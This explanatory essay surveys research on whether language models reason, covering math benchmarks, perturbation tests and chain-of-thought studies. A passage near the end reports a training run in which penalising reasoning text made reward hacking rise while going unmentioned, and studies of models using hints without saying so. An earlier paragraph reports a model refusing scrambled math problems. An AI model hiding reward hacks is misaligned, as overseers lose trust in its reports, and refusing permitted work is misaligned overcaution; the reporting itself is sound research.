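Minerva 540B added ten-digit numbers correctly more than 80 percent of the time. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store, so it must have had some method for adding. But it got only a little over 20 percent of 18-digit sums right. If each digit had carried the same independent chance of error as in the ten-digit sums, it would have got about 67 percent right (0.8^1.8 ≈ 0.67). As with the four-word names in Wei and colleagues' tests, the method extended to new cases but became less reliable as they got longer. These results don't show how the network adds, which researchers have studied in other models.

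Some of the smaller models' errors look like misapplied patterns. Given √400 = √81 + √n, Minerva 8B dropped the root signs and wrote 400 = 81 + n, which gives 319. The 62B model worked out that 20 = 9 + √n and got 121. Lewkowycz and colleagues classified the 8B model's errors on 201 problems that the 62B model solved, and found 82 cases of faulty reasoning and 70 of faulty calculation.

A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62B model's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each of the five difficulty levels. They estimate that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete in about 8 percent of the solutions with correct answers, and in 30 percent at the hardest level, a figure based on at most 20 solutions.

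A separate set of solutions was chosen because Minerva had reached the right answer only once in 256 attempts. One problem in this set asks how many whole numbers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. There are 226 numbers in that range and four are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), which leaves 222. Minerva cubed 25 and 250, counted the digits of the results in a confused way, got four by chance and answered 222.

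Such errors are easy for a reader to miss. Lewkowycz and colleagues list one solution as correct but too brief, although its reasoning is wrong. The problem is to multiply sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) by sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva treated the first factor as 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the second as 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and answered 0.09. The factors are really about 0.805 and 0.112. Their product is exactly 0.09 because sin(x + y) · sin(x − y) always equals sin²x − sin²y, so the two mistakes cancel.

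### The MATH benchmark since 2022

Scores on MATH rose quickly after Minerva. The best reached 94.8 percent by the end of 2024, the figure the forecasting site Metaculus used to settle Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). By then, most developers reported results on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. In January 2026, the top three models on *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard from the independent testing company Vals AI, scored 96.4, 96.2 and 96.0 percent, each one problem apart from the next. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

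Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between their scores are within the margin of error. They found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. Developers have moved on to harder tests, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 without a MATH-500 score.

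A score in the nineties on MATH could come from mastering the methods of competition mathematics or from training on the problems. The test has been public since 2021, and some models have clearly memorized parts of it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Neither model could complete any problem on a test from May 2025, after both had come out. Memorization has affected Minerva's university problems less than MATH, since Qwen could complete only one of the 272.

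Contamination can also mislead researchers about what a training method does. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when they gave rewards at random during reinforcement learning. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

Another limitation is that tests like MATH grade only the final answer, so a model can get full credit without sound reasoning (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026). Minerva's answer of 222 would get the same mark as one reached by counting the cubes correctly.

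## Do the results survive when problems are changed or made longer?

Lewkowycz and colleagues altered only twenty problems, too few to show whether Minerva depended on familiar numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple ran a similar but much larger test. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks, and they set conditions on what could fill the blanks so that the answers stayed sensible. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems. In one original problem, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The model has to work out that the tube held 14 balls. A variant may replace Sophie, the nephew and all the numbers, but the model still has to subtract the three known amounts from the total.

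### New names and numbers

Most of the 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, did worse on the variants than on the 100 original problems. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0 percent on the originals to 79.1 percent on the variants. It scored 88.6 percent when only the names were changed and 83.1 percent when only the numbers were. But the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0 to 94.9 percent, and that of Meta's Llama 3 8B rose slightly, from 74.0 to 74.6 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that contamination explains the higher scores on the originals. They also hypothesize that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

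GSM-Symbolic highlights how much a model's score varied between the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Luck alone could produce that much variation. If a model had an 80 percent chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and Gemma's was 3.0. The variation does show that Gemma solved some templates with one set of numbers and failed them with another, but occasional arithmetic slips would have the same effect.

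Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis allows for differences in difficulty between templates and for the 50 variants of a problem not being independent. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger than those in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not grow significantly. For example, the template for Sophie's toys draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, but the original numbers are 62 and 14. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

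The remaining drops did not all have the same cause. Microsoft's Phi-2 did significantly worse on the variants when it answered in words, but not when it wrote a short program and had a computer do the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training. The other models may also have been affected, since a comparison with only 100 originals can easily miss a real drop of a few points. But these drops can't support a general conclusion about language models. The models were also mostly small. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* classes only one of the open models, with 27 billion weights, as even medium-sized.

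Some newer models can cope with much stranger changes to the text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, in 13 ways, for example by reversing the word order or alternating the words of two problems. The prompt usually explained how to recover the original. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 percent for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53 percent for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer, which Golikov and colleagues attribute to its safety filters.

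Many of the failures probably came from trouble reading the text rather than from the mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99 percent when the lines of text ran alternately left to right and right to left, but 65 percent when the text ran down one column and up the next. The successes are also limited evidence of abstraction, because a model that has unscrambled a published problem could still recall a solution from training.

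### Irrelevant information

GSM-Symbolic is known mainly for another test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

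| Model | Original problems (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Irrelevant clause added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Every model did worse, including the reasoning model o1-preview, which lost 17.5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight solved variants of the same problem, without the extra clause, into the prompt. Llama 3 8B still scored only 19.6 percent and Phi-3-medium 30.2. Surprisingly, two weaker models improved a lot, Gemma 2B from 4.7 to 48.3 percent and Mistral 7B from 16.2 to 62.5. They may have copied the steps of the solved variants, which is the right approach here, even though Mirzadeh and colleagues designed the problem to expose this kind of pattern completion.

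The drop could also mean that the models took the clause as a hint. People seldom mention that five kiwis are small unless it matters, so a solver might reasonably guess that the question is about kiwis of normal size. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 variants. Across all 945, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged the added clause truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

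One rejected clause says that three of Qasim's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3 ...". That plausibly changes his score, so a model that uses it has not made a mistake. A clause that passed says that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, but the question is about a later month.

The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the re-run used the version that was current when the original paper came out, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why the drop disappeared. A score near 95 percent on 117 problems has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the re-run cannot exclude a small effect, but a loss of 32 points would have been obvious.

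However, the re-run may have selected problems that were too easy. A judge is likely to call a clause ambiguous if a solver could easily think it is relevant, so the filter may have removed the hard distractions along with the unfair ones. The judge, GPT-5.5, is also a language model, so if language models tend to mistake irrelevant details for relevant ones, it would have rejected exactly the problems that expose this weakness. The judgments were also unreliable. GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent of the problems, while Claude Opus, as a second judge, would have kept 36 percent, and their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection, which is reassuring, but both judges could have made the same mistake.

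A careful reader would count the small kiwis in the kiwi problem, but the models left them out and answered 185. It is still disputed whether this is a failure of reasoning or a normal reading of an odd question. Researchers could test this by giving the same problems to people. Until they do, the original drop in accuracy is poor evidence that models cannot reason. The re-run shows that models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, but not how well they handle an irrelevant clause that is tempting to use.

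### A simple problem with unstable answers

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a problem where ambiguity is less of a concern. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

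Averaged across versions of the problem, most models answered correctly less than 40 percent of the time. GPT-4o did best with 59 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 51 and GPT-4 with 48. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right on one and almost always wrong on another, although only the numbers had changed. None of the numbers was larger than 7, so arithmetic cannot explain the difference. The models also did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. They could do each part of the problem but did not reliably combine them.

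A model that represented the problem as "Alice's sisters plus Alice" should not do well with some small numbers and badly with others. This uneven performance is therefore better evidence of pattern completion than the GSM-Symbolic results, at least for the models of 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues admit that their problems lack variety, and they do not explain why particular numbers raise or lower accuracy.

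Training on a problem can hide such a weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice problem, solved all four versions almost every time. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on a similar, unpublished problem involving both Alice and Bob. The team produced the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on versions of the original problem. They suspect that Claude's training data had also included the problem, but they could not check.

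Reasoning models did better but were often still unstable. On a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 percent, and its accuracy varied widely with the numbers used, although it scored 97 percent on MATH-500. A smaller Qwen model trained on R1's chains of thought scored 94 percent on MATH-500 and 0.3 percent on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged above 70 percent on a group of such problems. These results may reflect a more general method, but the researchers could not rule out contamination because the models' training data is secret.

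### Changed rules and symbols

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method the same. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules, in what they called counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so the solver carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two left over. GPT-4 was much better at addition in base 10 than in base 9. Someone who understands place value can use it in any base, so the gap suggested that much of GPT-4's skill was specific to base 10. But people are also slower and less accurate in an unfamiliar base, so a lower score can come from a lack of practice or a lack of understanding.

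In a related test, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept ordinary addition but replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8 percent of sums right with ordinary digits and 7.5 percent with symbols. GPT-4o fell from 93.4 to 9.6 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 from 98.9 to 16.1 percent. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule for addition.

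Their own example of a failure is less clear-cut. The problem is 1364 + 2638 written in letters, as "dieh + aeir". The model worked through the columns from right to left, correctly added 4 and 8 to get 12, and carried the 1. In the next column it correctly added 6 and 3 to get 9, but then wrote that adding the carried 1 still gives 9. In the column after that, it gave 3 + 6 as 8. At least in this case, the model followed the school procedure in unfamiliar letters but did not reliably add single digits in them.

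Other results from the same study are consistent with the idea that the models' skills are tied to familiar digits. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, its accuracy rose from 83.0 to 97.2 percent with digits but fell from 0.6 percent to zero with symbols. Many models were also worse at adding numbers of four to six digits than numbers of eight to ten, which is hard to explain if they apply one method at every length. The way a model's tokens group the digits may be part of the reason. Small models often got a sum right in one order but wrong when the two numbers were swapped. Any model that makes frequent random mistakes would show this pattern, though Yan and colleagues treat it as a failure to grasp addition.

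Training on long chains of thought improved addition when symbols replaced the digits. On a measure of how well models add individual digits, Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.8 percent with ordinary digits and 0.8 percent with symbols. A Llama model of the same size, trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scored 68.9 percent with ordinary digits and 42.9 percent with symbols. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would do. In each of these tests, the rule was either familiar or stated. Results are harder to interpret when a model must work out an unstated rule, as in the tasks discussed later.

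### More steps

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made their problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The longest version also takes 25 percent off bills above $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

Adding two clauses to each problem lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9 to 88.0 percent and Gemma 2 9B's from 79.1 to 41.8 percent. Gemma lost 11 points with the first clause and another 26 with the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this accelerating decline as a sign of pattern matching. But they acknowledge that an added clause does not always add exactly one step, and a discount that applies only above a certain total may be harder to handle than another price. GPT-4o's score hardly changed with one added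 clause (93.9 percent), so not all models show the same decline.

Multiplication gives better control over length. The school method needs nine products of single digits for two three-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit numbers, plus carrying and adding. Dziri and colleagues (2023) represented such calculations as graphs that show which steps depend on which. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues' summary, when models solved a problem correctly, complete parts of its graph had appeared in the training data much more often than when they got it wrong. This pattern would be expected if the models were joining remembered pieces of calculations, but also if they had learned a general but unreliable method and made fewer mistakes on the parts they had practiced most.

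Apple's best-known test of longer problems is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which shares several authors with GSM-Symbolic. It used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Adding disks makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules, and a computer can check every move. Reasoning models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size they showed what the paper calls "complete accuracy collapse".

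Critics replied that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could write. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and even at five tokens per move, listing them would take more than 160,000 tokens. Critics also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river in a small boat, had no solution, and the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. That mistake affects only the river puzzle, and the output limit matters only for the largest towers, since a list of 1,023 moves is short enough for a reasoning model to write.

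Occasional slips could also add up to something like a collapse, as on any long problem. A model that knows the method but gets one move in a thousand wrong would solve five disks about 97 percent of the time (0.999³¹ ≈ 0.97), ten disks about 36 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36) and fifteen disks practically never. Nezhurina and colleagues similarly object that tests like this one change difficulty and length together, so a failure is not clear evidence of poor generalization. The collapse shows that the models could not carry out a simple procedure reliably for very long, but they may still have known the procedure.

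In the Quanta Magazine essay, Kambhampati interprets the collapse as the limit of how many steps a model's training lets it follow. He thinks newer models have raised that limit unevenly, mostly without learning the underlying algorithm. Bubeck calls the Apple results wrong and blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem, but the essay gives no test results to support this, and Bubeck works for the company that makes those models. He also says repeating the experiments would be interesting. A useful repeat would record where the first wrong move occurs, since random slips would be spread over the whole solution, while a model without a general method might fail at the same kind of move each time.

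Length can also lower scores when the individual problems are no harder. Golikov and colleagues had models solve several unrelated competition problems in one reply and graded only the last. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion weights, did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. The researchers measured attention in some of these models and found that 10 to 16.5 percent of it in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. They attribute the drop to this attention, but did not test whether removing it would restore the score.

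### Right once or right every time

By late 2026, the best models rarely failed simple questions, so researchers looked for inconsistency instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Those in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each model answered every question six times without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

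| Model | Single try (%) | All 16 tries (%) | All 16, mathematics and symbols (%) | All 16, vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |

These five models averaged 86 percent on the strict measure, although each could solve at least one question in every family. Kelly and colleagues call a model's best performance over several tries its ceiling, and what it achieves every time its floor. A model with a high ceiling and a lower floor can produce the right answer, but whether it does so depends on chance or on details that should not matter.

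The errors are concentrated in a few questions, so chance alone does not explain the gap. If they were spread evenly, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶), much less than the real figure. But a model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so it usually had the skill that the family required. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant and seldom failed the other three. Something about that variant must be hard for models, even though Kelly and colleagues had checked that its logic was the same.

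In mathematics, the gap between best and worst performance has become small. Misread images caused 73 percent of all wrong answers, and these errors are not evidence about how a model reasons. About 8 percent of wrong answers look more like the pattern completion that critics describe, because the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the errors.

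The test makes models look somewhat less reliable than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed. People also make mistakes on these questions. They answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly on a single try, lower than any of the five models in the table, and nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right. An occasional failure on an easy question therefore doesn't rule out understanding it. Failures that depend on the wording, like those on the question about Alice's brothers, matter more to the dispute. In mathematics, the best models of 2026 are much less sensitive to wording than the models of 2024 were.

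## Does the written reasoning do the work?

A transformer's calculations pass through a fixed number of layers before it writes each token. A longer prompt lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the result becomes part of the input and the network can continue from it, starting again at the first layer. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as increasing the network's "effective depth" with the length of the written reasoning.

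### What written steps make possible

Theorists make the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, stays the same for every input length n. The total number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and all except NOT can take any number of inputs. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0 because many gates can work at once.

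P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It contains all of TC0. Theorists believe it also contains much more, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as open the question of whether the two classes are equal.

Earlier work had established that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the power added by written steps depends on how their number grows with the input length n. If it grows only logarithmically, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. If it can grow polynomially in n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

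Tracking five shuffled objects shows the difference between answering immediately and writing out the steps. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Someone swaps the first and second, which gives BACDE, then the second and fifth, which gives BECDA, and so on. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can follow any number of swaps. But no transformer of fixed depth can immediately give the final order for every number of swaps, unless TC0 equals NC1, a class that theorists believe is larger. If the transformer writes down the order after each swap, it only has to make one swap at a time.

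Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on sequences of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20 percent, the same as guessing one number out of five. Transformers that wrote the order after each shuffle solved the task. The researchers also trained transformers to predict the same intermediate orders without being able to use them as input. These still did badly, so the extra information in the training examples does not explain the improvement.

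Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. A transformer of constant size can solve these problems by writing out the solution. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately would have to grow faster than any power of the input length. In experiments on these and two other tasks, direct answers were mostly less than 60 percent accurate. Models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and did well on inputs longer than those in training.

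The theorems describe what a transformer with ideal weights could do on inputs of every length. They do not show that training finds such weights, and a real network may have enough layers for the inputs it is given. Shuffles can be combined in pairs, and the results in pairs again, so a thousand shuffles take only about ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). On a long enough sequence of shuffles, the tokens have to carry the intermediate orders, but the theorems allow them to do so in a code that no person would recognize.

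### Dots and swapped records

On some problems, the tokens a model writes before its answer can help even if they contain no reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to write a row of dots before its answer. Each problem was a list of numbers, and the model had to say whether it included three numbers whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every place. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, the model that wrote dots first scored 100 percent, while a model that answered immediately scored 66 percent, which was close to chance.

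Dots can help because each one gives the network another position at which to calculate. One position can add the first and second numbers while another adds the first and third, and the next layer can look for a number that cancels each sum. The positions work in parallel, so dots do not let a transformer solve problems outside TC0, and they should not be expected to help with tracking cups through a long series of shuffles. This may also explain why a row of dots did not help with the word problems that Wei and colleagues used.

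The model did not easily learn to use the dots. Half of its training examples showed the sums of all the pairs in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. It also failed to use the dots when the written examples followed a method in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning. So ordinary text may seldom teach a model to calculate this way.

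*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether the content of a reasoning chain has to be correct. The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a standard search program exploring it square by square, and a correct path. For other models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so that each record described a search of an unrelated maze. On new mazes of the same kind, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0 percent, the model trained with correct records solved 79.9 percent, and the model trained with swapped records solved 83.3 percent.

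| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records (%) | Swapped records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1 | 95.4 |

A record of a different maze doesn't show where the path is, so the models trained on swapped records must have found the path inside the network. The group argues in *Position* (2025), a paper against describing such text as thinking, that a consistent pattern in the training data may be what matters. The maze study has a result that fits this idea: accuracy fell when the researchers swapped a small share of the records, but recovered as they swapped more.

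The models trained on correct records did usually write correct ones. On mazes without loops, 97.7 percent of their correct paths came with a fully valid record. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the figure should be 100 percent if the record produces the path, but that standard is strict because a single illegal step among thousands of tokens makes a record invalid. Their reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence against the record producing the path. The reward depended only on the path. On grids with random walls, this training raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

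These were small models trained on one task, although fine-tuning the larger Qwen3 8B gave broadly similar results. Mathematics in ordinary language may be different, because fine-tuning on worked solutions helps much less when steps are shuffled or missing. Text can therefore help a model without describing its calculation, but the content may still matter sometimes.

### How much individual steps matter

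Researchers cannot check a long chain of reasoning in ordinary language as mechanically as a search record. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, instead measured how much each step affects the answer in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They cut off the chain after the step, added "The final result is", and recorded the probability of the answer the model had reached with its full chain. Then they slightly changed the numbers in the step and recorded the probability again. They also repeated the comparison with the numbers in all earlier steps changed, to see whether the step could lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps were unreliable. The step's score is the average size of the two differences. If changing the step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 in the first comparison and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second,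 the step scores 0.15.

The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were passages in which the model appeared to check its own work.

These percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless. In the test, the model must answer right after the step, so a step that only prepares for later ones, such as the choice of a method, may score close to zero. This could partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the rest back to Nemotron, which kept most of its accuracy. But the remaining text could contain the results of the deleted steps.

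A better test is whether a model can write the shorter chains itself. After fine-tuning on 300 shortened chains, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model used a third fewer tokens per MATH problem (488 instead of 732), and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent. That reduction is smaller than one might expect from the share of decorative steps.

### Chains on unfamiliar tasks

If the written steps produce the answer, a model that knows each step should combine them in new ways. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

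The models got everything right on combinations from training. When training included every combination except moving the first letter twice, they always wrote the correct steps for that combination but answered only 0.01 percent of those tasks correctly. When they had learned the two different operations in only one order and had to apply them in the other, their steps were always wrong but their answers were always right. The order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so the models could write the steps they knew and still answer correctly.

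In these experiments, the written steps clearly did not determine the answer in the way a reader would assume. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. That is a broad conclusion to draw from models trained on three combinations of two operations, since this training did little to teach them that operations combine freely. Performance on the new task also improved quickly when it supplied about 0.015 percent of the data in further training.

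The paper's theorem does not settle the matter either. It sets an upper limit on how far the error on new tasks can exceed the training error, and this limit rises as the new tasks differ more from the training data. A model can still do well when the limit is high, and the limit applies to any learner, with or without a chain of thought. The models that Feng and colleagues trained handled inputs longer than those in their training data.

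The paper also describes a commercial Gemini model that was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. The model reasoned that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the question correctly.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

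A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the answer. To test this, researchers can add something to the prompt that sways the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the chain mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to a summary by Zhao and colleagues at Northeastern and Berkeley, that study and several from 2025 found that models can rely on hints or biases without acknowledging them. Other studies found that a model may settle on an answer before it finishes its chain.

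A model that follows a hint does not need its written reasoning to reach the answer, so these tests are weaker evidence about problems it can solve only by writing out steps. In *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research*, sevdeawesome (2024) argues that models will have trouble hiding their reasoning on such problems because doing it inside the network is much harder. The theory supports this for long serial problems, although a model could still write its intermediate results in a form that people misread.

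Training can also weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the chain of thought as well. According to the passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

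If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of how often it happened, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a similar run without the penalty on the text, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalized run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

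However, leaving the text alone does not make it faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. Outsiders cannot check whether the strongest models do so, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw text.

### What Mitchell, Kambhampati and Bubeck conclude

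In a summary of the evidence for Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell says that chains of thought make models more accurate, that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it is not useful because researchers can take it out. The first two points have good support. How far the third holds depends on the task, since a model tracking shuffled cups may need every cup order it writes down.

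Kambhampati believes that models work by approximate retrieval, in which case the chain of thought only makes a model more likely to retrieve something suitable. He compares the chain to words that people mumble to jog their memory. Related words may help, but their exact meaning hardly matters. This would explain why dots and irrelevant records can work, and why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where training can reward answers that a computer has checked.

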